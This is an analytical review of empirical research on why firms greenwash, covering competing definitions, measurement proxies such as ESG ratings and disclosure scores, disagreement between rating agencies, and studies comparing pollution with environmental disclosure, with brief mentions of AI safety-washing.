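# What drives firms to greenwash: the empirical evidence, and which drivers apply to frontier AI developers

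## What is greenwashing, and what would count as explaining it?

Greenwashing is making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in the 1980s, after staying at a hotel that asked guests to reuse their towels for ecological reasons but had no real environmental strategy. *Mapping the greenwashing research landscape* (Forliano, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) recounts this in a review of 97 business and management articles, most of which examine what greenwashing is, which firms do it, or how it affects them. Greenwashing matters commercially as well as morally, since some customers and investors favour clean products and firms and need to tell them from dirty ones. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) warned that if misleading claims go unchecked, these people may stop believing any environmental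 claims, and a firm that really cuts its pollution would then earn little credit for it.

People who study AI companies' safety claims look to research on greenwashing because the problem is similar. Outsiders care about a quality they cannot easily check, and the company largely chooses what to tell them. The essay *Beware safety-washing* treats safety-washing as closely related to greenwashing. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot about how ‘AI washing’ became*, argues that a lack of standards, audits and penalties lets companies oversell AI now, much as it let them oversell sustainability before.

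### Two definitions

Most research works with one of two definitions, both from 2011, and they do not pick out the same firms.

In *Greenwash*, the economists Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define greenwashing as selective disclosure. A firm publishes good news about its environmental or social performance and withholds the bad news, which gives the public too favourable a picture. They reject the dictionary's word, "disinformation", because it implies false messages, and they argue that activists mostly complain about true facts taken out of context. Their example is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress. The company had these systems on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law imposed the strictest standards in the industry.

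The management scholars Delmas and Burbano define greenwashing as combining poor environmental performance with positive communication about environmental performance. A firm can meet this definition without withholding information or making false claims.

A company with a good overall record that stays quiet about one toxic spill is greenwashing by Lyon and Maxwell's definition but not by Delmas and Burbano's. The reverse is true of a heavy polluter that runs an advertisement showing flowers growing out of a smokestack, an image Shell once used, because the picture discloses no fact. In *The Means and End of Greenwash*, Lyon and Montgomery (2015) criticise both definitions. Delmas and Burbano's works only if somebody can add up everything a firm does to air, water and climate and call the total good or bad. Lyon and Maxwell's covers only "hard" information, the kind outsiders can verify,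 and misses vague claims and imagery. Lyon and Montgomery prefer a broad definition that covers any communication that leads people to think too well of an organisation's environmental practices or products.

On their view, greenwashing need not be deliberate, because what people take from a message depends partly on who they are. If most shoppers think "all natural" means organic, the phrase misleads them when it appears on a product that is not organic, even if the firm did not intend to mislead. Forliano and colleagues, however, cite several scholars who reserve the word for a clear intent to deceive, and they find that it still has no settled definition. The broader definition is more practical for counting cases, because outsiders can seldom observe intent.

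The definitions all describe a gap between the record a firm communicates and its actual record. Organisation theorists call this kind of gap decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations need the approval of outsiders, and can win it by adopting the structures outsiders expect while running their daily work separately. For example, a company might set up a sustainability department but give it too few staff and no influence, or announce a policy and never act on it. Lyon and Montgomery add a subtler version, in which the firm does what it promised but the action does little for the goal. They mention firms that adopt biofuels to slow global warming when it is unclear that biofuels help. Greenwashing is only the part of decoupling in which firms overstate their record, since decoupling also includes firms that do more than they say.

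### Firms and products, truths and lies

Environmental claims can be about a whole company or a single product. TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas group, made a company-wide claim when it advertised its ambition to reach net zero, meaning emissions cut to near zero with removals balancing the rest. In October 2025 a Paris court found that the campaign was likely to mislead consumers because the company did not specify that it was following its own scenario for carbon neutrality and was still increasing its oil and gas production, according to Bloomberg Law's *TotalEnergies Gets Court Rebuke for Misleading Net Zero Vow* (2025). The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to publish the judgment on its website for 180 days. TotalEnergies said it would not appeal, according to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025).

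Delmas and Burbano use LG refrigerators as a product-level case. Ten models carried Energy Star, a US government-backed label for efficient appliances, although they did not meet its standard and the energy figures on their labels were wrong.

Greenwashing claims also differ in whether they are false, regardless of whether they concern a firm or a product. Royal Caribbean's claim was true but misleading, while Volkswagen lied in advertising "Clean Diesel" cars that supposedly cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 90 percent. In its complaint, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the cars emitted up to 4,000 percent more than the legal limit and that Volkswagen had fitted them with devices to mask this during government tests. CBS News' *FTC sues VW over false "Clean Diesel" ad claims* noted that the company had by then admitted installing the software, so its intent doesn't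 have to be inferred.

False claims and misleading truths take different evidence to expose. One accurate emissions test is enough to refute Volkswagen's claim, whereas a critic of Royal Caribbean had to find out about the other 23 ships. Misleading truths also seem to be very common. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2007 survey by TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, which judged that 57 percent of the products it examined were marketed on a narrow virtue, such as recycled content in paper, without mention of larger harms, such as the energy and water used to make the paper. What such marketing does state is usually accurate.

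### Four kinds of firm

Delmas and Burbano turn their definition into a grid that classifies firms by their environmental performance and by whether they communicate about it. They call firms with poor performance "brown" and firms with good performance "green".

| | Brown firm | Green firm |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates positively | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| Stays silent | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

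The grid has no row for firms that advertise their own failings, because Delmas and Burbano assume that a brown firm would gain nothing by doing so. They acknowledge that performance and communication each vary along a spectrum, and that they use boxes for simplicity.

A firm can start greenwashing in two ways. A vocal green firm can let its environmental performance slip while it keeps running the same advertisements, or a silent brown firm can start making green claims. Either firm can stop greenwashing by cleaning up or by dropping its claims. A study that counts only misleading claims will score both as success, even though a brown firm that goes silent pollutes as much as before.

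### The 2011 list of drivers

Why would a brown firm start talking? Delmas and Burbano sort the possible reasons, which they call drivers, into three levels.

External drivers come from a firm's surroundings. Some lie outside the market, such as weak or uncertain rules and how closely activists, non-governmental organisations and journalists watch firms. Others are market pressures from consumers who want green products, investors who want green companies, and competitors who have already begun to advertise themselves as green. Organisational drivers are features of the firm that shape how it reacts, including its size, industry, profitability, staff incentives and ethical climate, how well its departments communicate, and how slowly it changes. Individual drivers are managers' habits of mind, such as excessive optimism and impatience.

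Delmas and Burbano treat regulation as the most important driver. Its direct effect is that firms risk little by greenwashing when enforcement is weak. They also describe indirect effects. Without mandatory, reliable data, consumers and investors cannot check what a firm tells them, and managers who are unsure of the penalty are more prone to wishful thinking. Drivers at different levels therefore affect one another, and a study that isolates one driver may partly be measuring the effect of another that influences it.

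The framework also does not always predict whether a factor will encourage or discourage greenwashing. A large company with a famous brand has more to gain from looking green but also attracts more scrutiny, and only data can show which effect is bigger.

Two features limit what the list can explain. The first is that Delmas and Burbano hold environmental performance fixed. They give sensible reasons: a firm can change its advertising much faster than its operations, and other scholars had already studied performance at length. But the framework therefore explains only changes in what firms say. It covers a poor performer that starts making green claims, but not a good performer that keeps making them as its record worsens. It also leaves out the possibility that a single pressure could change both claims and performance. Investors who demand greener companies might get more green claims,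 cleaner factories, or both, and whether greenwashing rises depends on the mix.

The other limit is that Delmas and Burbano derived their list from earlier findings in management, strategy, sociology and psychology, not from data on what greenwashing firms have in common. Their argument about ethical climate, for example, starts from studies that found more unethical behaviour in organisations whose norms favour self-interest. Since greenwashing is unethical behaviour, they infer that brown firms with such norms are more likely to greenwash. That is plausible but could be wrong. For instance, a marketing team may sincerely believe an inflated claim, in which case norms about honesty would not stop the team from making it. Forliano and colleagues call the paper seminal, and its three levels still help to organise the field, but its list is a set of well-argued hypotheses.

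### Measuring the record: ESG and emission scopes

To test an item on that list, a researcher first needs some measure of the firm's actual record to compare with what it says.

ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance". Pollman (2024), in *The Making and Meaning of ESG*, traces the term to *Who Cares Wins*, a 2004 report from a joint initiative of the United Nations and a group of large financial institutions. The group wanted analysts to weigh matters such as climate risk, human rights and corruption when they valued companies, arguing that these could affect returns over ten years or more. It never defined the term precisely, and people have since used "ESG" to mean a set of investment factors, a kind of risk management, a synonym for corporate social responsibility, and a political stance. Commercial agencies sell ESG ratings, which score a company's record under the three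 headings, and researchers often use these ratings as data. The vague definition matters because a score designed to show investors how exposed a company is to environmental risk does not necessarily reflect how much harm the company does.

Emissions data are more concrete, though they have a trap of their own. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, divides a company's emissions into three scopes, which GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* sets out:

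- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers, furnaces and vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions along its value chain, from making the goods it purchases to the use of the products it sells.

The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' accounts. A power station's emissions count as Scope 1 for the station, Scope 2 for whoever runs an appliance on the electricity, and Scope 3 for the appliance's manufacturer. When drivers burn petrol, the emissions count as Scope 3 for the oil company. An oil company can therefore announce an accurate cut in Scopes 1 and 2 while emissions from the fuel it sells rise every year, and a researcher who looks only at those two scopes will conclude that the firm is honest. The categories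 may yet change in detail, because GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. The two bodies plan a public consultation for the second quarter of 2027.

### What evidence for a driver looks like

Suppose a researcher can score a firm's actual record, *P*, and how good its communications make that record look, *C*, on the same scale. The greenwashing gap is *G* = *C* − *P*. To show that something drives greenwashing, a study has to show that it widens *G*. If investor pressure raises *C* and *P* equally, firms talk more but don't greenwash more, so a study that counts only green talk can't identify a driver of greenwashing.

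The supposed driver also has to vary. If every firm in a sample faces the same weak law, researchers can't use that sample to learn whether weak laws lead to greenwashing. They need to compare firms under stricter and looser rules, or the same firms before and after the rules change.

Even then, there must be some reason to think the link is causal, and finding one is most of the difficulty. Lyon and Maxwell describe a case that shows why. From the mid-1990s, the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary register where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. A firm could report on single projects, so it could list its successes and leave out its total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participating electric utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, whereas the utilities that stayed out reduced theirs.

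The figures establish a gap and a correlation between that gap and joining the register, but they don't show that the register caused the greenwashing. The utilities chose whether to join, and perhaps those with rising emissions signed up because they had more need of a good story. If so, they might have found another outlet had the register never existed. The figures cannot show what the same utilities would have done without it.

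The best remedy would be to assign firms to conditions at random, but this is rarely possible with laws or investors. The next best is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the firms' control changes the driver for some of them but not for similar firms. For example, a law might require companies with more than 500 employees to publish audited emissions. A researcher could measure how much the gap changed after the law took effect among companies just above the threshold, then subtract the change among companies just below it. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or growing public concern about climate. The difference is an estimate of the law's effect, provided that the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups and that companies did not cut staff to stay below the threshold.

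A before-and-after comparison falls somewhere between the two. Delmas and Burbano cite studies which found that environmental reporting improved significantly after Australia made it mandatory in 1998. This is better evidence than a snapshot of firms that chose their own situation, because the rule came from outside. But there was no comparison group, so other changes in those years might have contributed to the improvement. Better reporting is also only indirect evidence about *G*, because a firm can file a fuller report and still exaggerate in its advertisements.

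## How is greenwashing measured, and do the findings depend on the measure?

The gap *G* = *C* − *P* is hard to measure because nobody publishes a company's communication and its performance on the same scale. Researchers use proxies instead, such as the wording of a sustainability report or a commercial rating. In *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger reviewed 111 studies that used such proxies for large numbers of firms, and found 120 measures in them. Some of these measures would give opposite results for the same company.

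### Disclosure, decoupling and recorded incidents

Twenty-three of the measures capture selective disclosure by comparing what a firm publishes with what it ought to publish. One of the best-known measures weights each item by the environmental damage behind it. Another, from Huang, Chen and Wang (2019), uses a list of 20 topics that an environmental report should cover, such as energy use, wastewater and pollution accidents. Researchers calculate the percentage of topics the firm omits and the percentage of covered topics it describes only vaguely. The score is the geometric mean of the two. If a firm covers 12 of the 20 topics, 9 of them only vaguely, the percentages are 40 and 75, and its score is √(40 × 75), or about 55 out of 100.

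A company that makes one vague statement and leaves out the other 19 topics would get about 97 on this score, although it has claimed almost nothing. Lublóy and colleagues object more broadly that no measure of selective disclosure accounts for what happens to the environment. A firm could halve its pollution, publish the same kind of report, and keep the same score.

Decoupling measures, which make up 78 of the 120, do include performance. In 27 of them, researchers analyse the text of company reports, for instance by counting sustainability words or scoring stated commitments, and compare the result with ratings, green investment or emissions. A few compare narrower data, such as the emission cuts firms reported and those they actually made. Lublóy and colleagues generally prefer decoupling measures, but some of these measures lack independent evidence of performance. In six of the text-based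 studies, researchers counted an environmental action as real if the company's own report described it with numbers or similar detail, so both the claims and the evidence of performance came from the company.

Only nine studies used recorded incidents. The other measures identify firms that are more likely to be greenwashing, but not specific misleading claims. One source of incidents is the list of greenwashing companies that *Southern Weekly*, a Chinese newspaper, has published every year since 2009. Xia and colleagues matched company reports against official environmental penalties and counted a firm as greenwashing if it had not disclosed its penalty. Others used RepRisk, a commercial database that collects criticism of companies from news and other public sources. For 2010 to 2021, RepRisk held about 15,000 cases of misleading communication, roughly two-thirds of them environmental.

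Incidents are the most concrete evidence of the three, but they depend on somebody noticing and on how researchers count. When ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, searched RepRisk's descriptions for the word "greenwashing", it found 257 controversies. When its experts read the descriptions, they found 630. The dependence on somebody noticing is a particular problem for research on drivers. Even if close attention from journalists makes famous companies more honest, those companies could have more recorded incidents than obscure firms, because journalists catch more of what they do. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that scrutiny causes greenwashing.

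Researchers have no dataset of verified greenwashing cases on which to test their scores, according to *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 works on using computer text analysis to find misleading climate communication. As a result, nobody knows how often a high score on any of these text measures corresponds to a misleading claim. Software can now identify climate-related passages almost perfectly in controlled tests, but it is much worse at telling a specific commitment from a vague one.

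### Half the studies are about Chinese firms

Of the 111 studies, 52 examined Chinese companies and 20 examined American ones. Another 30 had global samples, and nine covered other single countries.

Estimates of what restrains listed Chinese companies from greenwashing reflect Chinese regulators, newspapers and shareholders, and the same driver may work differently elsewhere. The measures may not work in other countries either. The review found Huang, Chen and Wang's score only in studies of China, where researchers can download all the necessary reports from a single database. Xia and colleagues' method works only where firms can keep a penalty quiet, and Lublóy and colleagues note that penalties typically become public anyway where disclosure rules are strict and the press is free.

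Ten Chinese studies that agree are weaker evidence than ten that agree from different countries, especially if the Chinese studies use the same measure. The global samples help, but they consist mostly of firms big enough for international data companies to cover.

### The most popular score

Thirty of the 111 studies used a score from *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures* (Yu, Luu and Chen, 2020). Yu, Luu and Chen applied the score to 1,925 large companies in 47 countries and territories. They define greenwashers as firms that publish large amounts of ESG data but perform poorly. They measure disclosure with a Bloomberg score of how much ESG data a firm publishes, and performance with a rating called Asset4.

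The two scores have different averages and spreads, so Yu and colleagues standardise them. They subtract the sample average from each firm's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ. The greenwashing score is then

*GW* = standardised disclosure − standardised performance.

A company whose disclosure is 1.2 standard deviations above average and whose performance is 0.5 below would score 1.2 − (−0.5) = 1.7. Yu and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign that the firm is disclosing large amounts of data to hide poor performance.

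Standardised scores average zero across the sample, so the difference between two of them does too. If every company's disclosure score rose by ten points while performance stayed the same, the average disclosure score would rise by ten points and no firm's *GW* would change. Even in a sample of entirely honest companies, some would score above zero unless all scored exactly zero. Researchers can therefore use the score to rank firms, but not to measure how common greenwashing is.

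Identifying misleading claims requires examining the claims themselves. According to Calamai and colleagues, Australia's competition regulator found misleading environmental claims at 57 percent of 247 businesses in a 2022 review, and an international network of consumer agencies found them on 40 percent of about 500 websites in 2020.

The ranking also gives a score of 1.7 to a company 2.5 standard deviations above average on disclosure and 0.8 above on performance, although that company performs well and Delmas and Burbano would call it a vocal green firm. A more serious problem is that Bloomberg's score measures the quantity of data, whether or not the data are flattering. A heavy polluter that publishes all its bad figures gets a high disclosure score and a poor performance rating, so it looks like a greenwasher. By Lyon and Maxwell's definition it is the opposite, since it has withheld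 nothing. If a polluter starts publishing precise figures on topics it used to leave out, its score falls on Huang, Chen and Wang's measure but rises on Yu and colleagues' measure.

Lublóy and colleagues make several more technical criticisms, mostly about how the score handles differences between industries. Yu and colleagues call their score "peer-relative", but it compares each firm with the entire sample, not just with firms in its industry. Suppose chemical companies typically disclose 0.8 standard deviations more than other firms. A typical chemical company with average performance would then score 0.8 and look like a greenwasher. Yu and colleagues later corrected for this by subtracting each industry's average score, and most of the studies that borrowed their method controlled for industry. Lublóy and colleagues would rather standardise disclosure and performance within each industry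 from the start, which only two of the 30 studies did.

Lublóy and colleagues also object to the weights. Bloomberg and Asset4 give different importance to the same topics, so Yu and colleagues recalculated Asset4's performance score with Bloomberg's weights. Lublóy and colleagues think Yu and colleagues should have applied Asset4's weights to Bloomberg's score instead, because Asset4's weights reflect what matters in each industry. Only six of the 30 studies mention adjusting the weights at all. In the others, a topic such as water use could count heavily in one score and lightly in the score subtracted from it.

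Finally, the score covers all of ESG, as do the measures in about half the studies in the review. Environmental and social goals can conflict, as when a new coal plant pollutes but provides cheap, reliable electricity. Including governance also complicates the study of boards. Yu and colleagues found that firms with more independent directors had lower greenwashing scores, but a performance rating that covers governance may reward independent directors directly. If it does, part of the association comes from how they built the score.

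### Why ESG ratings disagree

Yu and colleagues' method, like many others, requires a rating that reflects what a company actually does. The choice of rating agency matters because agencies disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

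Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced the disagreement to three sources:

- Measurement accounts for 56 percent. Agencies assess the same thing with different indicators, so one may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits.
- Scope accounts for 38 percent. One agency includes lobbying, for example, and another leaves it out.
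- Weight accounts for only 6 percent. Agencies differ over how much each category should count.

Agencies also disagree because most of them grade a firm against its industry peers but draw the industries differently. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv compares with food and drink companies and MSCI compares with tobacco companies. In a simulation that used data from two agencies and minimized differences in the raw measurements, differences in peer groups explained about 30 percent of the disagreement at industry level.

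Berg and colleagues found a pattern in the disagreement between agencies. A firm that gets a high score from an agency in one category tends to get high scores from that agency in the others, as if the agency's general opinion of the firm had influenced each score. Systematic disagreement like this can bias estimates of a driver, whereas random disagreement would only make them less precise. For example, if an agency tends to overrate large companies, a researcher who uses its ratings for performance will find small gaps at those companies and may conclude that size discourages greenwashing. With a different agency's ratings, the effect could disappear. Berg and colleagues warn that the choice of agency may change a study's conclusions.

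### The same firms under two ratings

In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) tested whether this happens among 200 large European companies, 50 each from energy, materials, industrials and utilities. They studied fiscal year 2023, just before the EU began to phase in mandatory sustainability reporting under a new directive.

They measured communication using grades from CDP, a non-profit that runs a voluntary climate questionnaire for companies. They converted the grades to numbers, from 8 for an A to 0 for firms that failed to disclose. They measured performance as Scope 1 and 2 emissions divided by revenue, reversed so that cleaner firms scored higher. They then standardised both measures within each sector and subtracted performance from communication. The gap averages zero, like Yu and colleagues' score, and has a standard deviation of 1.27.

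Two company characteristics were associated with a wider gap. Companies in a flagship share index (Britain's FTSE 100, Germany's DAX 40, France's CAC 40 or Spain's IBEX 35) had gaps 0.78 points wider than other firms, after adjustment for sector and the other predictors. Companies that had endorsed the TCFD, a set of recommendations for reporting climate risks, had gaps 0.86 points wider than those that had not. The TCFD estimate is uncertain because only 19 of the 200 companies had not endorsed the recommendations, and it fell to 0.52 when Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki removed 16 unusually influential firms.

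The gap was smaller at companies that got a larger share of their energy from renewable sources, by 0.31 points per standard deviation (about 28 percentage points). It was also smaller at companies that put a larger share of their capital spending into environmental projects, by 0.22 points per standard deviation. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki argue that costly commitments like these are hard to fake, whereas endorsing a framework is cheap. They suggest that index members seek good grades because the funds that track an index use ESG scores.

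They found no effect of governance or outside monitoring. Their variable selection procedure dropped the share of women on the board, the number of financial analysts following the firm, and whether the Science Based Targets initiative, a body that checks corporate climate targets, had approved the firm's target. It also dropped profitability. They conclude that voluntary governance does not restrain greenwashing, but this goes further than the evidence, because a variable can drop out when its effect is too small to detect among 200 firms. In an alternative version of the model, companies with more independent directors had somewhat narrower gaps, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

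Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki then replaced the CDP grade with an environmental score from the data company LSEG and ran the same model on the same firms. The two versions of the gap correlated at only 0.54.

| Predictor | Effect on gap, CDP grade | Effect on gap, LSEG score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship index member | +0.78 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| TCFD supporter | +0.86 | +0.93 |
| Renewable energy share | −0.31 | −0.26 |
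| Environmental share of capital spending | −0.22 | −0.12 (not significant) |

Index membership had the strongest evidence of any driver in the original model, which used CDP ratings, but its effect vanished when LSEG ratings were used instead. Emissions were identical in both versions, so the change must come entirely from the ratings. After adjustment for the other predictors, index members score much better than other firms on CDP but not on LSEG. A researcher who used only CDP would therefore have reported that prominent companies greenwash more, but would have found no such effect with LSEG.

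The renewable-energy effect remained after the swap, and Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki call it their most robust finding. But the swap changed only the communication part of the gap. Firms that use more renewable energy will tend to have lower emissions, which improves their performance score and narrows the gap whichever rating is used for communication. The result may mainly reflect this link between renewable energy and emissions, and it is weak evidence that such firms describe themselves more honestly.

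The two ratings may also not measure the same thing. LSEG's ratings succeeded Asset4, which Yu and colleagues used to measure performance, while Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki use the environmental part of LSEG's ratings to measure communication. The conclusion about the index effect depended on the rating, but the effect may have disappeared because the new score partly reflects what firms do, rather than because the two agencies disagree about how well firms communicate.

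The study also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether the gap changed after a firm joined an index or bought renewable power. Honest firms may be more inclined to invest in renewables in the first place. The index variable separates firms in four countries from those in the rest of Europe, since a big Swiss or Swedish company would not normally be in any of the four indices, and the model does not control for country.

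How the model was selected is another reason for caution. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki started with 36 candidate variables and searched through 421 versions of the model. Ordinary significance tests assume the model was fixed in advance, so they overstate certainty after such a search. The researchers reply that theory had led them to expect the four surviving predictors. That helps, but they had listed eight hypotheses, and the search kept the four that fitted best. A fresh sample from another year, with a third and fourth rating, would be a better test.

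## Do the worst polluters make the most environmental claims?

Delmas and Burbano define a greenwashing firm as one that has a poor environmental record but talks as if it had a good one. Since 1980, accounting researchers have been testing whether companies that pollute more also say more about the environment, though they rarely use the word greenwashing. They compare how much environmental information companies publish, which they call disclosure, with how much the companies pollute. Some have found that dirtier companies disclose more, others have found that cleaner companies do, and there is a theory to explain each result.

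### Two predictions

According to legitimacy theory, companies disclose to protect their social acceptance. The theory assumes that a company can keep operating successfully only if it stays within the limits of what society finds acceptable (O'Donovan, 2002, *Environmental disclosures in the annual report*). A heavy polluter risks overstepping those limits and facing protests or new laws. Rebuilding its factories would take years, but it can describe its environmental policies and clean-up spending in the next annual report. A clean company has fewer critics to answer, so the theory predicts that poor performers disclose more.

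Voluntary disclosure theory, which comes from economics, predicts that companies with better environmental performance disclose more, mainly to influence investors. If investors expect stricter pollution limits but cannot tell which chemical companies will pay most to meet them, they will value every company as if it were average. That undervalues the cleanest company, which can raise its share price by publishing its emissions. The dirtiest company discloses little because it could not match those figures without lying, and being caught would be expensive.

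The economic argument works only for information that is hard to fake, because any company can say that it cares about nature.

### The studies behind the dispute

The earliest studies found no relation between how much companies polluted and how much they disclosed about the environment. The review *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) lists four that used data from the 1970s, none with more than 50 companies. Dennis Patten later objected that such early studies covered only four industries and ignored company size, although large companies tend to disclose more than small ones.

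Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, compared 131 American companies, controlling for size and industry. Patten measured pollution by a company's toxic releases in 1988 divided by its revenue, and disclosure by the environmental content of its 1990 annual report. Companies with more toxic releases disclosed more, and the relation was stronger outside the industries known for pollution. Patten's explanation was that companies outside those industries face little political pressure until a bad record attracts it. Companies in polluting industries, such as oil, presumably face that pressure whatever their record.

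*The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy* (Cho and Patten, 2007) compared environmental statements, with and without sums of money, in the financial reports of 100 American companies. It sorted the companies into groups of similar size by whether their industry was environmentally sensitive and whether the rating firm KLD judged their environmental performance better or worse. Worse performers and companies in sensitive industries disclosed more. The overall correlation between performance and disclosure was about −0.2.

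Cho and Patten sensibly left out anything about litigation. Polluters get sued more often, so they have more lawsuits to report, and counting those reports would make them appear to disclose more even if they never said anything flattering. Hughes and colleagues included litigation in a 2001 study of 51 American companies and found a stronger negative correlation of about −0.34.

Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) found the opposite in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*. They studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries: pulp and paper, chemicals, oil and gas, metals and mining, and utilities. They scored the companies' environmental and social reports and websites, rather than their annual reports, using an index based on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which publishes standards for sustainability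 reports. They measured performance by the share of its toxic waste that a company recycled and, separately, by its toxic releases relative to sales. By both measures, cleaner companies disclosed more, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.17.

It helps that the two measures agree, because the recycling share can make a heavy polluter look better than it is. A company that generates 1,000 tonnes of toxic waste and recycles 800 scores better than one that generates 100 tonnes and recycles 50, but it leaves 200 tonnes unrecycled instead of 50. Neither correlation is large, though. With a correlation of 0.2, performance accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in disclosure.

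The new index does not seem to explain the new result, because other studies that used it found different things. *Environmental Reporting and its Relation to Corporate Environmental Performance* (Clarkson, Overell and Chapple, 2011) applied it to 51 Australian mining and manufacturing companies, with 2002 to 2006 pollution data from the country's National Pollutant Inventory, and found that the heavier polluters disclosed more. Cho, Maurice and colleagues report mixed results from other studies that used the index. Connors and Gao found a correlation of 0.13 between performance and disclosure among 324 American electric utilities. Sutantoputra and colleagues found practically none among 53 Australian companies, and Cho, Guidry, Hageman and Patten found −0.30 among 92 American companies in basic materials, oil and utilities.

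### Promises and figures

Much of the conflict makes more sense if we separate hard disclosure, which outsiders can check, from soft disclosure, such as a statement of commitment. Voluntary disclosure theory is about hard disclosure, because only hard information distinguishes a clean company from an imitator. Soft disclosure can be enough for a company that wants to calm its critics.

The 2008 study already contained signs of this. *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most* (2007), a Rotman School of Management press release about the research, explained that companies shamed into disclosure by bad press tend to offer more soft information, such as saying that they have an environmental policy. Clarkson, Li and colleagues conceded that the economic theory could not explain every pattern in their data and that legitimacy theory explained some of the rest. In a 2007 dissertation on 74 American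 chemical companies, Ling found significantly more soft disclosure among those that disposed of a larger share of their toxic waste.

An invented example shows how the choice of index can reverse a result. Alder and Birch are paper makers of the same size, but Alder releases five times as much toxic waste. Alder's report is full of chapters on its values, tree-planting days and ambition to lead the industry, while Birch's is mostly tables.

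| | Alder (heavy polluter) | Birch (light polluter) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the report | 60 | 20 |
| Standard topics covered with a checkable figure | 2 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

Two researchers can both count the same companies' disclosures correctly and still support different theories. One who counts pages will find that the polluter discloses three times as much and will credit legitimacy theory, while one who counts checkable figures will find that the cleaner company discloses six times as much and will credit voluntary disclosure theory.

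Hummel and Schlick, in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, tested this reconciliation on 195 listed European companies for the reporting year 2011. They checked what each company published on 14 environmental and social topics. A company-wide figure that met GRI's minimum requirements counted as high-quality disclosure, and anything less as low-quality. They scored performance on eight indicators, including greenhouse gas emissions, waste and staff turnover, and compared each company with others in its industry. Better performers had more high-quality items, and worse performers had more low-quality ones. The pattern held whether or not companies had paid for outside assurance of their reports.

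These two findings are partly dependent on each other because a topic could count as high-quality or low-quality but not both. Among companies that addressed all 14 topics, those with more high-quality items necessarily had fewer low-quality ones. The study is therefore good evidence that cleaner companies publish a better mix of high- and low-quality items, but weaker evidence that dirty companies deliberately publish vague material. The companies also reported their own performance data, some of which Hummel and Schlick had to extrapolate to the whole firm.

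In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng (2024) find that among American listed companies, poor environmental performers disclose more environmental information that is unimportant to their finances and less that is important. Polluters can apparently satisfy the demand for openness while avoiding the topics that would worry shareholders. This fits the idea that dirty companies say most where claims are hard to check, although a financially unimportant figure can still be verifiable.

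Soft disclosure remains far more common than hard disclosure, at least on air pollution. GRI's *The air pollution reporting gap* examined the 2023–2024 reports of 1,000 listed companies and separated passages that only mention a pollutant from those that give an emissions value. Ninety-one percent of the companies published a sustainability report, but less than a third gave quantitative data, according to Consulting Magazine's *Firms talk up air pollution efforts but don't report the data* (2026).

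Air Quality News reported, however, that the companies that gave the most detail tended to be in chemicals, mining and construction materials, while those in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and transport gave less. The first group includes some of the dirtiest industries. So even if dirty companies are vaguer than their cleaner competitors, as Hummel and Schlick found, a comparison of whole industries may show the reverse. Heavy industry has probably had more practice at measuring its emissions, because regulators have long required it to.

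### Does disclosure improve a polluter's reputation?

Polluters would have little reason to make vague claims if those claims impressed nobody. A 2012 study by Cho, Guidry, Hageman and Patten used the environmental impact and reputation scores from *Newsweek*'s first ranking of the greenest companies in America. It found that companies with worse environmental performance disclosed more. They also had better reputation scores and were more likely to belong to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a share index meant for companies with strong sustainability records.

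We would expect this pattern if disclosure earns polluters a better reputation than they deserve. *A meta-analytic review of the sustainability disclosure–reputation relationship* combined the results of 92 articles and found a positive correlation between disclosure and reputation, but a correlation cannot show which came first. Companies with good reputations may disclose more because they have more to protect.

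*Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that the companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management practices tended to release more toxic substances and comply less well with environmental law. An investor who picked companies for the quality of their reporting could therefore end up with more polluting companies. Hummel and Schlick checked their analysis by repeating it with membership of the Dow Jones index as the measure of good performance, but the 2012 study weakens this check because it found that polluters were more likely to be members.

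### Which way the evidence leans

Cho, Maurice and colleagues combined 16 studies of 2,672 companies in a meta-analysis, which averages the studies' results and gives larger studies more weight. The average correlation between environmental performance and disclosure was 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.11. Correlations in the individual studies ranged from about −0.34 to 0.34, and differences in country, industry or the measures used did not explain this spread.

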